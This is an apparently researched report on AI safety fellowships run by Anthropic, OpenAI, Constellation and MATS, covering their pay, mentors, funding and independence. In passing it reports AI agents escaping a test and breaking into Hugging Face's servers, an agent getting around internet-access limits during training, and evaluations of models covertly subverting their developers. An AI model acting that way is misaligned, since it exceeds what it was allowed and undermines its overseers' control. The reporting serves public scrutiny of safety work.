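Other projects have been more directly useful to the company. One fellow developed a method that blocks whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic says this became a key part of the stricter protections it applies to its more dangerous models. Two other fellows, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, built AI agents that found vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. The agents also found two previously unknown flaws. Anthropic presented this as a warning that AI could now carry out profitable attacks without human help, but the paper might also encourage attackers.

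### The wider program of 2026

All of this work is recognizably about safety or security, but by the summer of 2026 the program also included work that was not.

Anthropic first advertised AI security as a separate track for the May and July cohorts, and ran it in partnership with the safety track. In the spring of 2026, it expanded the program across the company. The program now has five tracks: safety, security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. USC Viterbi (2026) lists the same five for January 2027.

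Anthropic rewrote the program's description at the same time. It had previously said that the program existed to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent", and it now writes of fostering "AI research and engineering talent". It had looked for people who were motivated by reducing catastrophic risks and wanted to move into safety research. Across the tracks, it now looks for people who want AI to be safe and beneficial for society and want to move into AI research.

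The new tracks differ greatly in how closely they relate to safety. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* describes the economics and policy fellows as studying subjects such as AI's effect on jobs, the governance of AI and early warning signs of future risks, and few people in the field would object to that. The reinforcement learning track is more open to objection. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at a task, and an "environment" is a set of tasks and a way to score the attempts. Fellows in this track may build environments for safety-related tasks, but they may also build ones that improve Claude's abilities in the fellow's own field of expertise, which is ordinary product development.

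The systems track is similar. WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*, a copy of the posting for January 2027, lists projects such as simulating AI chip workloads and making an open-source project run on more kinds of chip. It also lists infrastructure for other fellows' projects, which could help safety research a good deal, but most of the other projects would be just as useful to someone with no interest in safety.

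This can be viewed charitably, since safety research depends heavily on engineering, and people who have trained large models are better at studying how training goes wrong. Anthropic hasn't closed the safety track and says it has added mentors in more areas of safety research. It has also been fairly candid about the difference, calling some of the new projects "capabilities-focused", which means they concern what a model can do rather than how safely it does it. Anthropic supports the fellows on those projects directly, while Constellation supports the ones in safety and security. Anthropic planned to separate the two kinds of application, and for January 2027 it gave the systems and reinforcement learning tracks their own posting, with a workspace in San Francisco.

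The less charitable view is that Anthropic has expanded a successful recruiting program to cover the rest of its hiring needs. Recruitment was already part of the design in 2025, when Anthropic listed interest in a full-time job there among the signs of a good fit and said that earlier collaborations had given it "substantial evidence" about whom to hire. The program also makes financial sense as a way to recruit. At $125,000 per fellow and a hiring rate of 35%, Anthropic spends roughly $360,000 per hire, though this estimate combines today's costs with the hiring rate for all past cohorts. That is less than many senior AI researchers earn in a year, and the company also gets months of research from every fellow.

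The safety and security tracks still look like training for the field, with recruitment as a large side benefit for Anthropic. The systems track, and the part of the reinforcement learning track that improves Claude, look mainly like recruitment. The shared name makes the tracks easy to confuse, and Business Today's headline called the whole expanded program an "AI Safety Fellowship". Counting how many fellows are new safety researchers now requires the number in each track, which Anthropic hasn't published. This matters little for the 200 fellows so far, most of whom probably joined under the old terms, but it will matter more with each new cohort.

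### Anthropic's other fellowships and the Residency

In 2026 Anthropic opened two more fellowships, one for scientists and engineers and one for specialists in fields such as philosophy, economics and law. Both are separate from the Fellows Program and pay much more.

| Placement | Length | US pay as a yearly rate | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows Program | 4 months | About $200,000 | Technical people, with or without a PhD |
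| STEM and Conceptual Reasoning Fellowships | 4 months | $300,000–500,000 | Specialists, usually with a PhD |
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | $350,000–500,000 | Professors, founders and senior engineers |

The STEM fellowship is part of an effort to build what Anthropic calls an "AI scientist". A pilot group of more than 20 fellows has already produced tests and datasets that Anthropic uses in training Claude, according to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* describes the other fellowship, in which experts will test and improve how Claude reasons about questions with no single checkable answer. The subjects it mentions include AI safety, law and policy. These fellows get access to Anthropic's internal tools, which safety fellows mostly lack. The work may be worthwhile, but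 it is a way of buying expertise for a product, and counting it as safety training would be misleading.

The Anthropic Residency is closer to the original program. Anthropic opened a round in autumn 2026, with applications due by November 22. The residency is for people who have led ambitious technical work in other fields and want to work on making AI safe and beneficial. They don't need a background in machine learning. Each resident has an Anthropic mentor, a compute budget and time set aside for study, and chooses among problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined. Unlike most safety fellows, residents work with frontier models. Anthropic prefers that they work in its San Francisco offices.

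Anthropic presents the round as an adaptation of the Fellows Program for more senior people, though it had used the name before. A posting titled *Resident*, online by April 2024, offered six to twelve months to people from other fields who wanted to become machine learning researchers. The new version is shorter and seeks more senior people, because Anthropic expects that as models take over more of the routine work, the scarce skill will be deciding which problems are worth solving. Anthropic hopes residents will move into full-time AI research "whether at Anthropic or elsewhere", but notes that most of its own research jobs require a move to San Francisco.

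## The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026-27

On April 6, 2026, almost two years after it dissolved the Superalignment team, OpenAI announced its own fellowship. OpenAI's *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Fellowship* (2026) describes a pilot for outside researchers, engineers and practitioners, running from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors and are expected to produce a substantial piece of research by the end, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). The program is much closer to Anthropic's than to the Fast Grants.

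### Pay and terms

OpenAI promised a stipend in the announcement but gave the amount only in the application form. Scholars World, a listings site that reposted the form's terms, lists a stipend of $3,850 a week and up to about $15,000 a month for compute. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) reports the same figures. Anthropic pays its American fellows the same stipend and budgets about the same amount for compute.

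The stipend comes to about $81,000 over 21 weeks, and compute could add another $71,000. OpenAI might therefore spend around $152,000 on a fellow, not counting the workspace or the mentor's time. Its 2023 student fellowship paid $150,000 for a year.

Fellows can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley, which also helps to run Anthropic's program. Fellows in Constellation's own program, Astra, could easily be doing the same kind of work in the same building. They have a similar compute budget but are paid $8,400 a month, about half the OpenAI stipend.

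The entry requirements and selection process also resemble Anthropic's. Applicants went through a review of their application and references, then technical tests and interviews, and finally an interview with one or more possible mentors. The form was a little inconsistent about beginners, since it did not require published papers but listed prior research experience among the signs of a good fit.

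For applicants, the main difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's fellowships is visa support. OpenAI offered to support fellows on two common American visas for students and exchange visitors, and to consider other cases individually. Anthropic requires fellows to have the right to work already, so OpenAI's program was open to many people Anthropic excludes.

The form listed 16 potential mentors from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. If each took one fellow, the stipends and compute would cost OpenAI at most about $2.4 million, roughly a quarter of the Fast Grants budget. The actual cost could be higher or lower, because a mentor might take several fellows or none.

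Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the reposted terms cover who owns a fellow's work or whether the company may review a paper before publication. OpenAI said it was especially interested in work relevant to the wider research community, which suggests that it expects fellows to publish but doesn't guarantee that they can.

### From superhuman systems to present ones

OpenAI named seven priority areas: agentic oversight, high-severity misuse, robustness, ethics, ways to evaluate safety, safety methods that protect privacy, and scalable mitigations. It didn't define them in the announcement. Agentic oversight presumably means supervising AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human help. A privacy-preserving method might detect abuse without anyone reading users' conversations. High-severity misuse usually refers to things like help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks.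 "Scalable mitigations" could cover almost any safeguard that a company can apply widely.

None of the three directions that OpenAI preferred in 2023 appears by name. Agentic oversight covers part of scalable oversight, but weak-to-strong generalization and interpretability are no longer listed. Evaluation and robustness, which were among the other subjects listed in 2023, now have higher priority.

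The Fast Grants started from one problem, how people could supervise systems much smarter than themselves. For the fellowship, OpenAI asked for work on "existing and future systems", and most of its priorities apply to products already in use. The change is reasonable because AI agents now cause trouble. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But a newcomer interested in the older, more theoretical problem would find less encouragement in the new list.

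The list probably matters less than the mentors. It is so broad, ending with "among others", that nearly any safety project would fit, so mentors and applicants settle the actual topics when they talk. Gabriel Wu, one of the 16, also mentors at MATS, in fields including interpretability and theoretical alignment. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* lists much more specific projects from his colleagues, including data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from), jailbreaks that work against defenses the attacker has not seen, and conceptual work on the concentration of power. OpenAI's own fellows may well have similar options, but the company hasn't published a list of projects for them.

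### Working without internal access

Fellows get API credits but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. They can use the API to study how a released model behaves, but it gives them little direct evidence of why. They can't see OpenAI's training data, the versions of a model saved during training, unreleased models or usage logs.

A project that began at OpenAI two months after the fellowship shows how much this rules out. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations to assess its models from the inside. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the terms. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, nearly as long as the fellowship. They will assess four claims about "subversion", meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. A fellow could do something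 useful on only two of them:

- **Training did not give the model a reason to subvert.** Checking this requires the training data and records of what OpenAI rewarded, so a fellow can't do it.
- **Strong tests do not bring out subversion.** A fellow can run such tests on released models, but not on a model still in training.
- **Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.** Only someone with the internal logs could tell.
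- **The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.** A fellow can study this question on open models, but can't try out the monitoring systems that OpenAI actually uses.

OpenAI can evidently give outsiders access to its systems when it wants to. It has understandable reasons not to do so for newcomers in a pilot, including security and trade secrets. The lack of access also has some benefit for the fellows. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable. It has much less reason to ask for cuts from a fellow who has seen nothing confidential.

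Fellows can still do a lot with an API. They can try thousands of prompts on a model, attack its safeguards, or put it in a simulated workplace, as Anthropic's fellows did in "Agentic Misalignment". They can also use a model as a research tool. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate artificial data and to have language models judge the results. But the researchers also needed a British computing cluster, which the UK AI Security Institute gave them access to, and they wrote that the work would have been impossible without it. OpenAI's fellows have more options than someone with only credits, because their compute budget can presumably also pay for rented machines.

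Fellows get the same kind of access that other outsiders can apply for through OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which offers up to $1,000 in credits for its publicly available models. The fellowship provides far more money for that access, but its main advantage, as at Anthropic, is the mentor. Someone who works on the internal systems can tell a fellow which questions are worth asking, even if they can't always explain how they know.

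MATS might offer closer contact with OpenAI's data than OpenAI's own program does. The OpenAI safety team's projects at MATS include using "production data", which normally means records of real use, to build tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. It isn't clear whether MATS fellows would handle those records themselves.

### The dispute over the timing

Earlier on the day OpenAI announced the fellowship, *The New Yorker* published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", an investigation of OpenAI's chief executive. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) put its length at 16,000 words. *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (Semafor, 2026) highlighted the investigation's account of memos in which OpenAI staff had collected alleged deceptions by Altman.

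The Next Web focused on the article's reporting about safety. OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams and dropped safety from the list of its most significant activities in its tax filings. When the reporters asked to speak to people working on existential safety (preventing AI from threatening humanity's survival), a company representative replied, "What do you mean by existential safety? That’s not, like, a thing." OpenAI posted about the fellowship on social media at 12:12 p.m., a few hours after the article appeared, and Farrow publicly pointed out the timing.

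OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 and its AGI Readiness team that October, when Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, left. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which had existed for 16 months and which The Next Web describes as Superalignment's successor.

OpenAI explained in 2024 that it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. It made a similar change in July 2026, when it merged safety with research under a new vice president and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Such a merger can bring safety researchers closer to the models they worry about, but it can also leave them without a leader who has the standing to demand computing power or a delay. Leike's complaint that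 his team had been "struggling for compute" suggests that a lack of standing was already a problem before the first merger.

Any connection between the article and the fellowship is much less certain. OpenAI must have planned the program earlier, because it can hardly have arranged 16 possible mentors, a host and an application process in one morning. But it knew the article was coming, because the reporters had approached it for interviews, and it could have picked the day with the article in mind. No public evidence shows whether it did.

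Some readers may also infer that OpenAI was replacing its own safety work with cheaper work by outsiders. The Next Web didn't claim this. It observed that the fellowship directs outsiders to work on safety questions independently of the company and doesn't rebuild anything inside it, and left open whether the outside work could replace internal work.

The fellows can't literally replace a team that checks models before release, because they can't see the models until then. OpenAI also still has safety staff, including the mentors, and has been hiring more. Its job posting *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* describes an in-house team that turns real failures of OpenAI's agents into training material. The posting doesn't show whether such teams are large enough or whether anyone listens to them, but it suggests that the company isn't handing the work to outsiders.

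A more modest criticism, and one harder to dismiss, is that for perhaps a few million dollars OpenAI got favorable news about safety when it was under attack for closing safety teams, while the fellows have no say over what it releases. OpenAI said it wanted to support independent research and "develop the next generation of talent", but a program can do that and also improve the company's image. When The Next Web published its article, OpenAI had not publicly answered the specific claims in it.

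### The first months

OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by July 25. It doesn't appear to have published their names or how many there are, and no paper, benchmark or dataset from the program seems to be public. The lack of results means little while the fellows are still working, but without the number of fellows, nobody can work out the acceptance rate or what the pilot cost.

OpenAI has also not publicly announced a second round. By mid-September, Constellation's Astra program was already seeking fellows for 2027 (Isaac O, 2026, *Astra Fellowship 2027*), and Anthropic had planned a cohort for January. OpenAI may want to see what the pilot produces first.

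Less than two weeks after the fellows started, OpenAI paused much of its work on its most capable models. On September 20, an agent in a training run had got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The pause covered training, evaluation and any use of those models with tools, which OpenAI said it defined broadly.

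OpenAI doesn't seem to have said whether the pause affected the fellows. It should have made little difference, because under the program's terms they work mainly with open models and public APIs. A fellow studying agents could have had a problem if OpenAI had also restricted tool use through its API, but there is no public indication that it did. Mentors may have had less time, since many work on the kind of safety problem that caused the pause.

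The fellows had more reason to worry about OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers around the start of October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, were on the list of potential mentors. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

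OpenAI denied this. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their open letter. OpenAI also said many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organizations. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company gave no more specific reason, so outsiders have no good way to judge between the two accounts.

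Whether Korbak or Wang had taken on any fellows is not public. If they had, those fellows lost their mentor within about three weeks of starting, and nobody has said who took over. The firings could also affect other fellows. Wang wrote that they sent OpenAI's staff the message that they could be next if they worked closely with outside safety groups. A mentor who shares that fear may well become more guarded with a fellow, who is also an outsider and relies on the mentor for anything that can't be learned through the API.

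## Company money and staff in independent programs: Constellation and MATS

Korbak and Wang, two of the safety researchers OpenAI fired, are also listed as mentors for Astra, the fellowship that the nonprofit Constellation runs in Berkeley. Astra is an independent program, but Constellation uses the same staff to help run the OpenAI and Anthropic fellowships. MATS has taken very little from the companies apart from their employees' time, but that time gives those employees a good deal of influence over what MATS fellows study.

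### Three fellowships, one host

Constellation started as an office. According to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space*, the funder gave $3 million in June 2023 for a workspace used by people from about 20 organizations, including some of the funder's own staff. Constellation was then a project of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group. It has since become a separate nonprofit that also runs events, helps people found new organizations and receives more than 300 visitors a week.

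Constellation first ran Astra for three months in early 2024, and for a time listed it among its past programs. It brought the fellowship back with a cohort that started in January 2026, and Kidd credits former MATS staff with the revival. Astra now lasts five months, and each technical fellow's stipend and compute total about $117,000.

Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists 45 mentors and uses an asterisk to mark three who take part through their employers' own fellowships: Korbak and Wang, whom it still lists at OpenAI, and Joe Benton of Anthropic. Someone who works with Benton is presumably an Anthropic fellow, on Anthropic's pay and terms, though Constellation doesn't say so. An applicant who missed the asterisk could easily expect an independent fellowship with a lab mentor and end up in the lab's own program.

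Most of the arrangement is public, but some important parts are not:

| | Astra | Anthropic Fellows (safety and security) | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the fellows | Constellation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who mentors | Mostly nonprofit and foundation staff | Mostly Anthropic staff | OpenAI staff |
| Who selects | Constellation; the mentors' role is not public | Constellation manages applications and interviews; who makes the final choice is not public | OpenAI's mentors hold the last interview; who makes the final choice is not public |
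| Legal employer | Not public | An unnamed outside firm in 2025; not public since | Not public |
| Who supports the fellows | Constellation | Constellation | Constellation, at least in part |
| What the company pays Constellation | Nothing known | Not public | Not public |

A single team at Constellation, which Peter Wallich co-leads, supports all three programs, including their research management. The companies seem to have handed over much of the administration and kept the mentors, the topics and the budget. That makes sense for them, since Constellation already has the office and the experience, and running a fellowship takes a lot of work unrelated to AI.

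Company fellows who work in the building probably benefit too. They can eat lunch with people who have no connection to their sponsor, and may hear objections to their projects that nobody at the company would raise. Some of these outsiders also supervise company fellows. Owain Evans, an Astra mentor, helped mentor the Anthropic fellows' work on subliminal learning.

The risk is that Constellation comes to see the companies as clients. An Astra fellow writing something damaging about OpenAI's safety practices would get help from a team that also looks after OpenAI's fellows. There is no public sign that Constellation has discouraged such work. But the arrangement would be easier to trust if Constellation published its contracts with the companies, or at least said what they pay and whether they can end the agreement at short notice.

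Company fellowships may also compete with independent ones for mentors. Henry Sleight, who now works at Constellation, was an Astra fellow under Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic. The only Anthropic mentor on the current list takes part through Anthropic's own program. One former fellow's case is weak evidence of a trend, but competition is plausible because a researcher with time for two fellows will probably take them from their employer's program if there is one.

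### What Constellation earns

Constellation has long charged for some of its services. On an older page of its website, it offers workspace to people from nonprofits, universities, governments and AI companies, and notes that "fees apply". Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center* reproduces figures from the 2023 tax return, including $1,062,306 in income from services, about 18% of the year's revenue of just under $6 million. Most of the rest was a one-time transfer of $4.3 million from Redwood when Constellation became a separate organization.

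Some of that service income may have come from AI companies renting desks, but the figures don't identify the customers. None of it can have been for the company fellowships, because Anthropic didn't announce its pilot until December 2024.

Revenue then doubled to $12.6 million in 2024, according to Lucido Data's *Constellation Research Center Inc*. Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc* gives $13.1 million and the same assets, but doesn't state the year. Neither source separates fees from donations. The growth probably came from philanthropy, since Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses* records two grants in June 2024 totaling $16.75 million, partly for residencies and fellowships. Good Ventures is Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, and Open Philanthropy recommended the grants. With the $3 million for the office and another $3.2 million in Open Philanthropy's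 *Constellation — General Support*, the grants total about $23 million.

Constellation's 2025 tax return will be the first to cover a full year of company fellows. Constellation filed its 2023 return in mid-November 2024, so on the same schedule it would file the 2025 return in November 2026, and the return would become public some time later. It should show whether service income has risen, but probably not who paid, because American nonprofits report such income by type of service and don't have to name their customers.

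The fees could matter to Constellation without being essential. For example, if it charged the companies $10,000 for each of 100 fellows a year, it would earn $1 million, about 8% of its 2024 revenue. Losing that would hurt the team that supports the fellows but would be unlikely to force Constellation to close its building. The real fee could be much higher, particularly if Constellation also handles the fellows' pay.

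### Astra's mentors

Companies supply three of Astra's 45 mentors, or 7%, but they have a larger share in technical work. Astra has one stream for machine learning research and another for strategy and governance, and all three company mentors are among the 11 in the machine learning stream. Of the other eight, five are from Redwood, two are from Evans's nonprofit, Truthful AI, and one is from SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Neither stream has a mentor from a government institute.

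Coefficient Giving employs 13 of the 45 mentors, far more than any company does. All 13 are in strategy and governance, where they make up more than a third of the mentors. Coefficient Giving has also been Constellation's largest known donor, and Constellation's interim chief executive, Nicole Ross, used to work there. If company fellowships are a concern because one organization provides the money and supervision and may later offer a job, Coefficient Giving's role at Astra deserves the same scrutiny.

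Unlike an AI company, Coefficient Giving doesn't sell the systems that the fellows study, so a fellow who finds a serious flaw in a model doesn't harm the funder's business. But a fellow who thinks the funder's whole strategy is mistaken could be in an awkward position, and so could Constellation.

Astra also trains some of its own future mentors. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began work on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, while they were fellows, and later helped found the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. Aryan Bhatt went on to lead a team at Redwood. All three now mentor for Astra. Alumni like these are probably the best long-term way to avoid relying on companies for supervision, though a fellow takes a few years to become a mentor.

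### MATS has company credits but no company cash

In a notice on a mailing list for mathematicians and computer scientists, DMANET (2026), MATS calls itself "philanthropically-funded". Its list of donors supports this. No AI company appears among the cash donors for 2024 or 2025, although three companies gave credits or software on which MATS put a value:

| Year | Total cash donations | From Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures | Company credits and software, estimated value |
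|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6.2M | $4.0M | Anthropic, $35,000 |
| 2025 | $20.9M | $20.0M | Google, $100,000 |
| 2026 | Not yet listed | Not yet listed | OpenAI, $120,000 |

Thinking Machines, another AI company, also gave research grants in 2025, which MATS lists as non-cash donations without stating their value. The other three gifts total $255,000. Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, so the companies' gifts of known value over about a year and a half would pay for about six fellows, and MATS could replace that money without much trouble.

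MATS depends far more on Coefficient Giving than on company money. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures together provided about 65% of its cash in 2024 and 96% in 2025. Kidd's description of MATS as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" understates this dependence. The same donors pay for the extensions. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* lists two grants totaling $2.3 million for extensions for the winter 2024–25 cohort alone.

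It isn't clear whether MATS avoids company cash on principle. It publishes a conflict of interest policy, but its donor page gives no rule about cash from AI companies, and MATS may just not have needed any. The donor list starts in 2024, when MATS became independent of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that had handled its finances. A few small gifts, such as $50,000 from Schwab Charitable, came through charitable accounts that don't reveal the original donor. There is little reason here to suspect hidden company money, but applicants could learn more from a written policy on company money than from two years of donation records.

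### What donated time is worth

The companies' main contribution is their researchers' time. If a mentor is paid $500,000 a year and spends half a day a week mentoring, the same assumptions used for Anthropic's own mentors, their time over twelve weeks is worth about $11,500. At that rate, 22 mentors in one summer would contribute as much as all the credits and software to which MATS has assigned a dollar value since 2024. The true figure could be lower, since some mentors may do part of the work in their own time.

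Either way, the sum is small next to MATS's budget. Coefficient Giving could cover the financial loss if every company mentor left, but MATS can't hire people who train Claude or ChatGPT to mentor for half a day a week unless their employers agree. These mentors' time is valuable because few others know what they know, and because mentors have a say at nearly every stage of a fellowship.

The influence starts before anyone applies. Each mentor or team describes a "stream", which is roughly a list of the subjects they want to supervise. MATS's *Arthur Conmy* gives a good example. Conmy, a research engineer at Anthropic, names three areas that he finds promising:

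- interpretability for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer;
- getting models to show strange behavior that nobody trained into them on purpose;
- model organisms, where the strange behavior is deliberate.

Applicants choose streams, so the stream descriptions affect who applies. The tests, the project and the extension all depend partly on the mentor. An Anthropic employee who mentors can therefore affect who enters the program, what they study and how long they stay, even though Anthropic has given MATS no cash and MATS is independent of the company by the usual financial measures.

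How far this serves a company's interests depends on the mentor. Conmy says he is interested in directions that the fellows are excited about, and his three areas would attract researchers anywhere. He went through MATS and worked at Redwood and Google DeepMind before joining Anthropic, so he may well have brought his interests with him. But a company doesn't have to tell its employees what to propose, because it hires people whose interests suit its research, and they then suggest projects they know how to supervise.

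MATS's research managers and blind reviews of extensions should help a fellow whose mentor is careless or overbearing, but they do much less about topics that no mentor offered.

### Mentors from outside the companies

The obvious reply is that company researchers are only some of the mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced the largest program so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and named five groups that would take fellows:

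- Anthropic's Alignment Science team;
- the British government's AI Security Institute;
- Redwood Research;
- ARC, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit known for theoretical work;
- LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer kinds of AI.

Only one of the five groups belongs to a company, so applicants who don't want to work with a lab can choose another group. This is an advantage over a lab-run fellowship. The groups also have different priorities. A fellow at LawZero might work on a different way of building AI, while one at Anthropic would more likely work on making systems like Claude safer.

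But the five are examples and can't show what share of the 100 mentors work at companies. MATS also put the companies first in the call for its first autumn cohort, *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship apply by June 7th*, which listed five employers of its mentors, starting with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS evidently thinks these names attract applicants, and it is surely right. If most applicants prefer the company streams, company mentors will get the strongest candidates even if they are a minority.

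Having mentors from a variety of organizations makes MATS much less vulnerable if one company withdraws. With 100 mentors for 120 fellows, losing one mentor would leave only one or two fellows without supervision. MATS could still pay them and try to find them a mentor at another organization. Losing all of one company's mentors would not stop the program, but it would be more serious, especially for projects that need someone who knows how that company trains its models.

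MATS has also moved to three fellowships a year, and Kidd described plans for a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. This growth will require more mentors. AI companies employ many of the potential mentors, so the share of mentors who work at these companies may rise even if nobody at MATS intends it.

### Two claims of 80 percent

Constellation says that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. MATS says that about 80% of its alumni who graduated before 2025 now work full-time in AI safety or security. These rates would be impressive for any training program, but the evidence for them is weaker than their similarity suggests.

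Constellation doesn't give the size of the cohort, the date of the count or how it found out where people were working. But it names employers, including Redwood, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and two government institutes, and gives a few cases that anyone can check, such as Michael Chen, who joined METR's policy team straight after the fellowship. The claim is believable for a small and very selective group. Constellation expects many fellows to join the organizations that take part in Astra, so a high placement rate is partly a result of how the program is designed.

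MATS has published more about its methods, at least for an earlier figure. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports a 2024 survey of alumni of the first four programs. Only 72 people, or 46% of those alumni, answered. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, including 49% who had a job or internship and 29% who were doing research independently. The rate among all the alumni would have been about 36% if none of the others were working on alignment, and about 90% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field are less likely to answer surveys about it, so the true rate was probably somewhat below 78%.

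The 29% are independent researchers, who often live on short-term grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made many such grants, has since closed. Constellation counts only full-time roles, and by that stricter standard the MATS survey's figure would be closer to 49%.

MATS doesn't explain in its recent announcements how it arrived at the newer figure of 80%. It surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, from people in nearly every cohort up to that summer. Kidd counted 446 alumni around then, so the response rate was roughly 28%. *C8 — Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the replies, describes the survey as "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni". The 80% deserves less confidence than the 78% from 2024 if it comes from this survey, but more if MATS looked up every graduate.

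In June 2026, MATS was still quoting the figure for pre-2025 alumni, which excludes the larger recent cohorts. This is reasonable, since many recent fellows would still have been in their extensions. The number of papers is more up to date and much easier to check. The total in the June notice is more than 200, with over 12,300 citations.

Both programs' figures also depend on what people call safety work. One respondent (1.4%) to the 2024 survey chose "working/interning on AI capabilities", and later replies brought the total to three alumni. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, and one of the two described the job as both alignment and pretraining. The third worked at a startup incubator on companies meant to make AI safer. Someone else in the same job could easily have chosen the alignment option, and MATS would then have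 counted them toward the 78%.

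## Pooled funds: the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project

Pooled funds reverse the arrangement at MATS. Companies give cash but are supposed to let someone else choose the recipients, so that they can't easily favor their allies or turn down their critics.

The AI Safety Fund and the UK's Alignment Project pay for research projects, not fellowships. They train people only when a project happens to employ a student, a postdoc (a recent PhD graduate on a temporary research contract) or a newcomer to research.

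### The AI Safety Fund under Meridian

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. Philanthropists also contributed, and the companies didn't say how much of the money was their own. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* says the fund would help the companies keep a promise they made at the White House that year to make it easier for outsiders to find and report weaknesses in their systems. The fund would mainly support new ways of testing models for dangerous abilities.

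The companies chose the Meridian Institute to run the AI Safety Fund. Meridian was an American nonprofit that mostly worked on issues such as climate, food systems and public health. Its advisory committee for the fund included independent experts and experts from AI companies. The companies could therefore give advice from the start, though it isn't clear how much influence the committee had.

The AI Safety Fund made its first grants in April 2024, only to researchers it had approached. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, projects had to study models that companies had already released, rather than models still in training. Fellows at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly work under a similar limit.

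Open calls followed in November and December 2024. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), on cybersecurity, offered $350,000 to $600,000 for a project of up to a year. The fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024) set a limit of $500,000. The fund had a conflict-of-interest policy. In both calls, it described itself as "independent of its funders" and told applicants that criticizing those funders would not disqualify them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published a comparable promise to its fellows.

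### The companies' association takes over

The Meridian Institute (2025), which administered the fund, announced on May 12, 2025, that it was closing because it was running out of money. It blamed a shrinking supply of work and a bad year for American nonprofits. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' association, took over the fund and has managed it directly ever since, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. There is no sign that the companies pushed for this change, and the Forum was the obvious organization to step in.

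In December 2025 the Forum announced 11 grantees from more than 100 proposals, an acceptance rate of at most about 11%. The grantees had received more than $5 million in total, an average of roughly $460,000 each. Cybersecurity proposals had been due on January 20, so some applicants may have waited almost 11 months for an answer, though the Forum could have told them privately much earlier.

It isn't clear who chose the 11. They applied under Meridian's rules, and Meridian may have done much of the reviewing before it closed. The Frontier Model Forum mentions a rigorous review but doesn't name the reviewers.

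On paper, the change makes the fund much less independent. The companies used to pay an outside body to run it, and now their own association runs it, using the philanthropists' money as well as theirs. The Forum still says it supports independent research, but its current page about the fund doesn't repeat the promise about critics or explain who reviews proposals. The Forum could undo much of the damage by naming its reviewers and renewing the promise.

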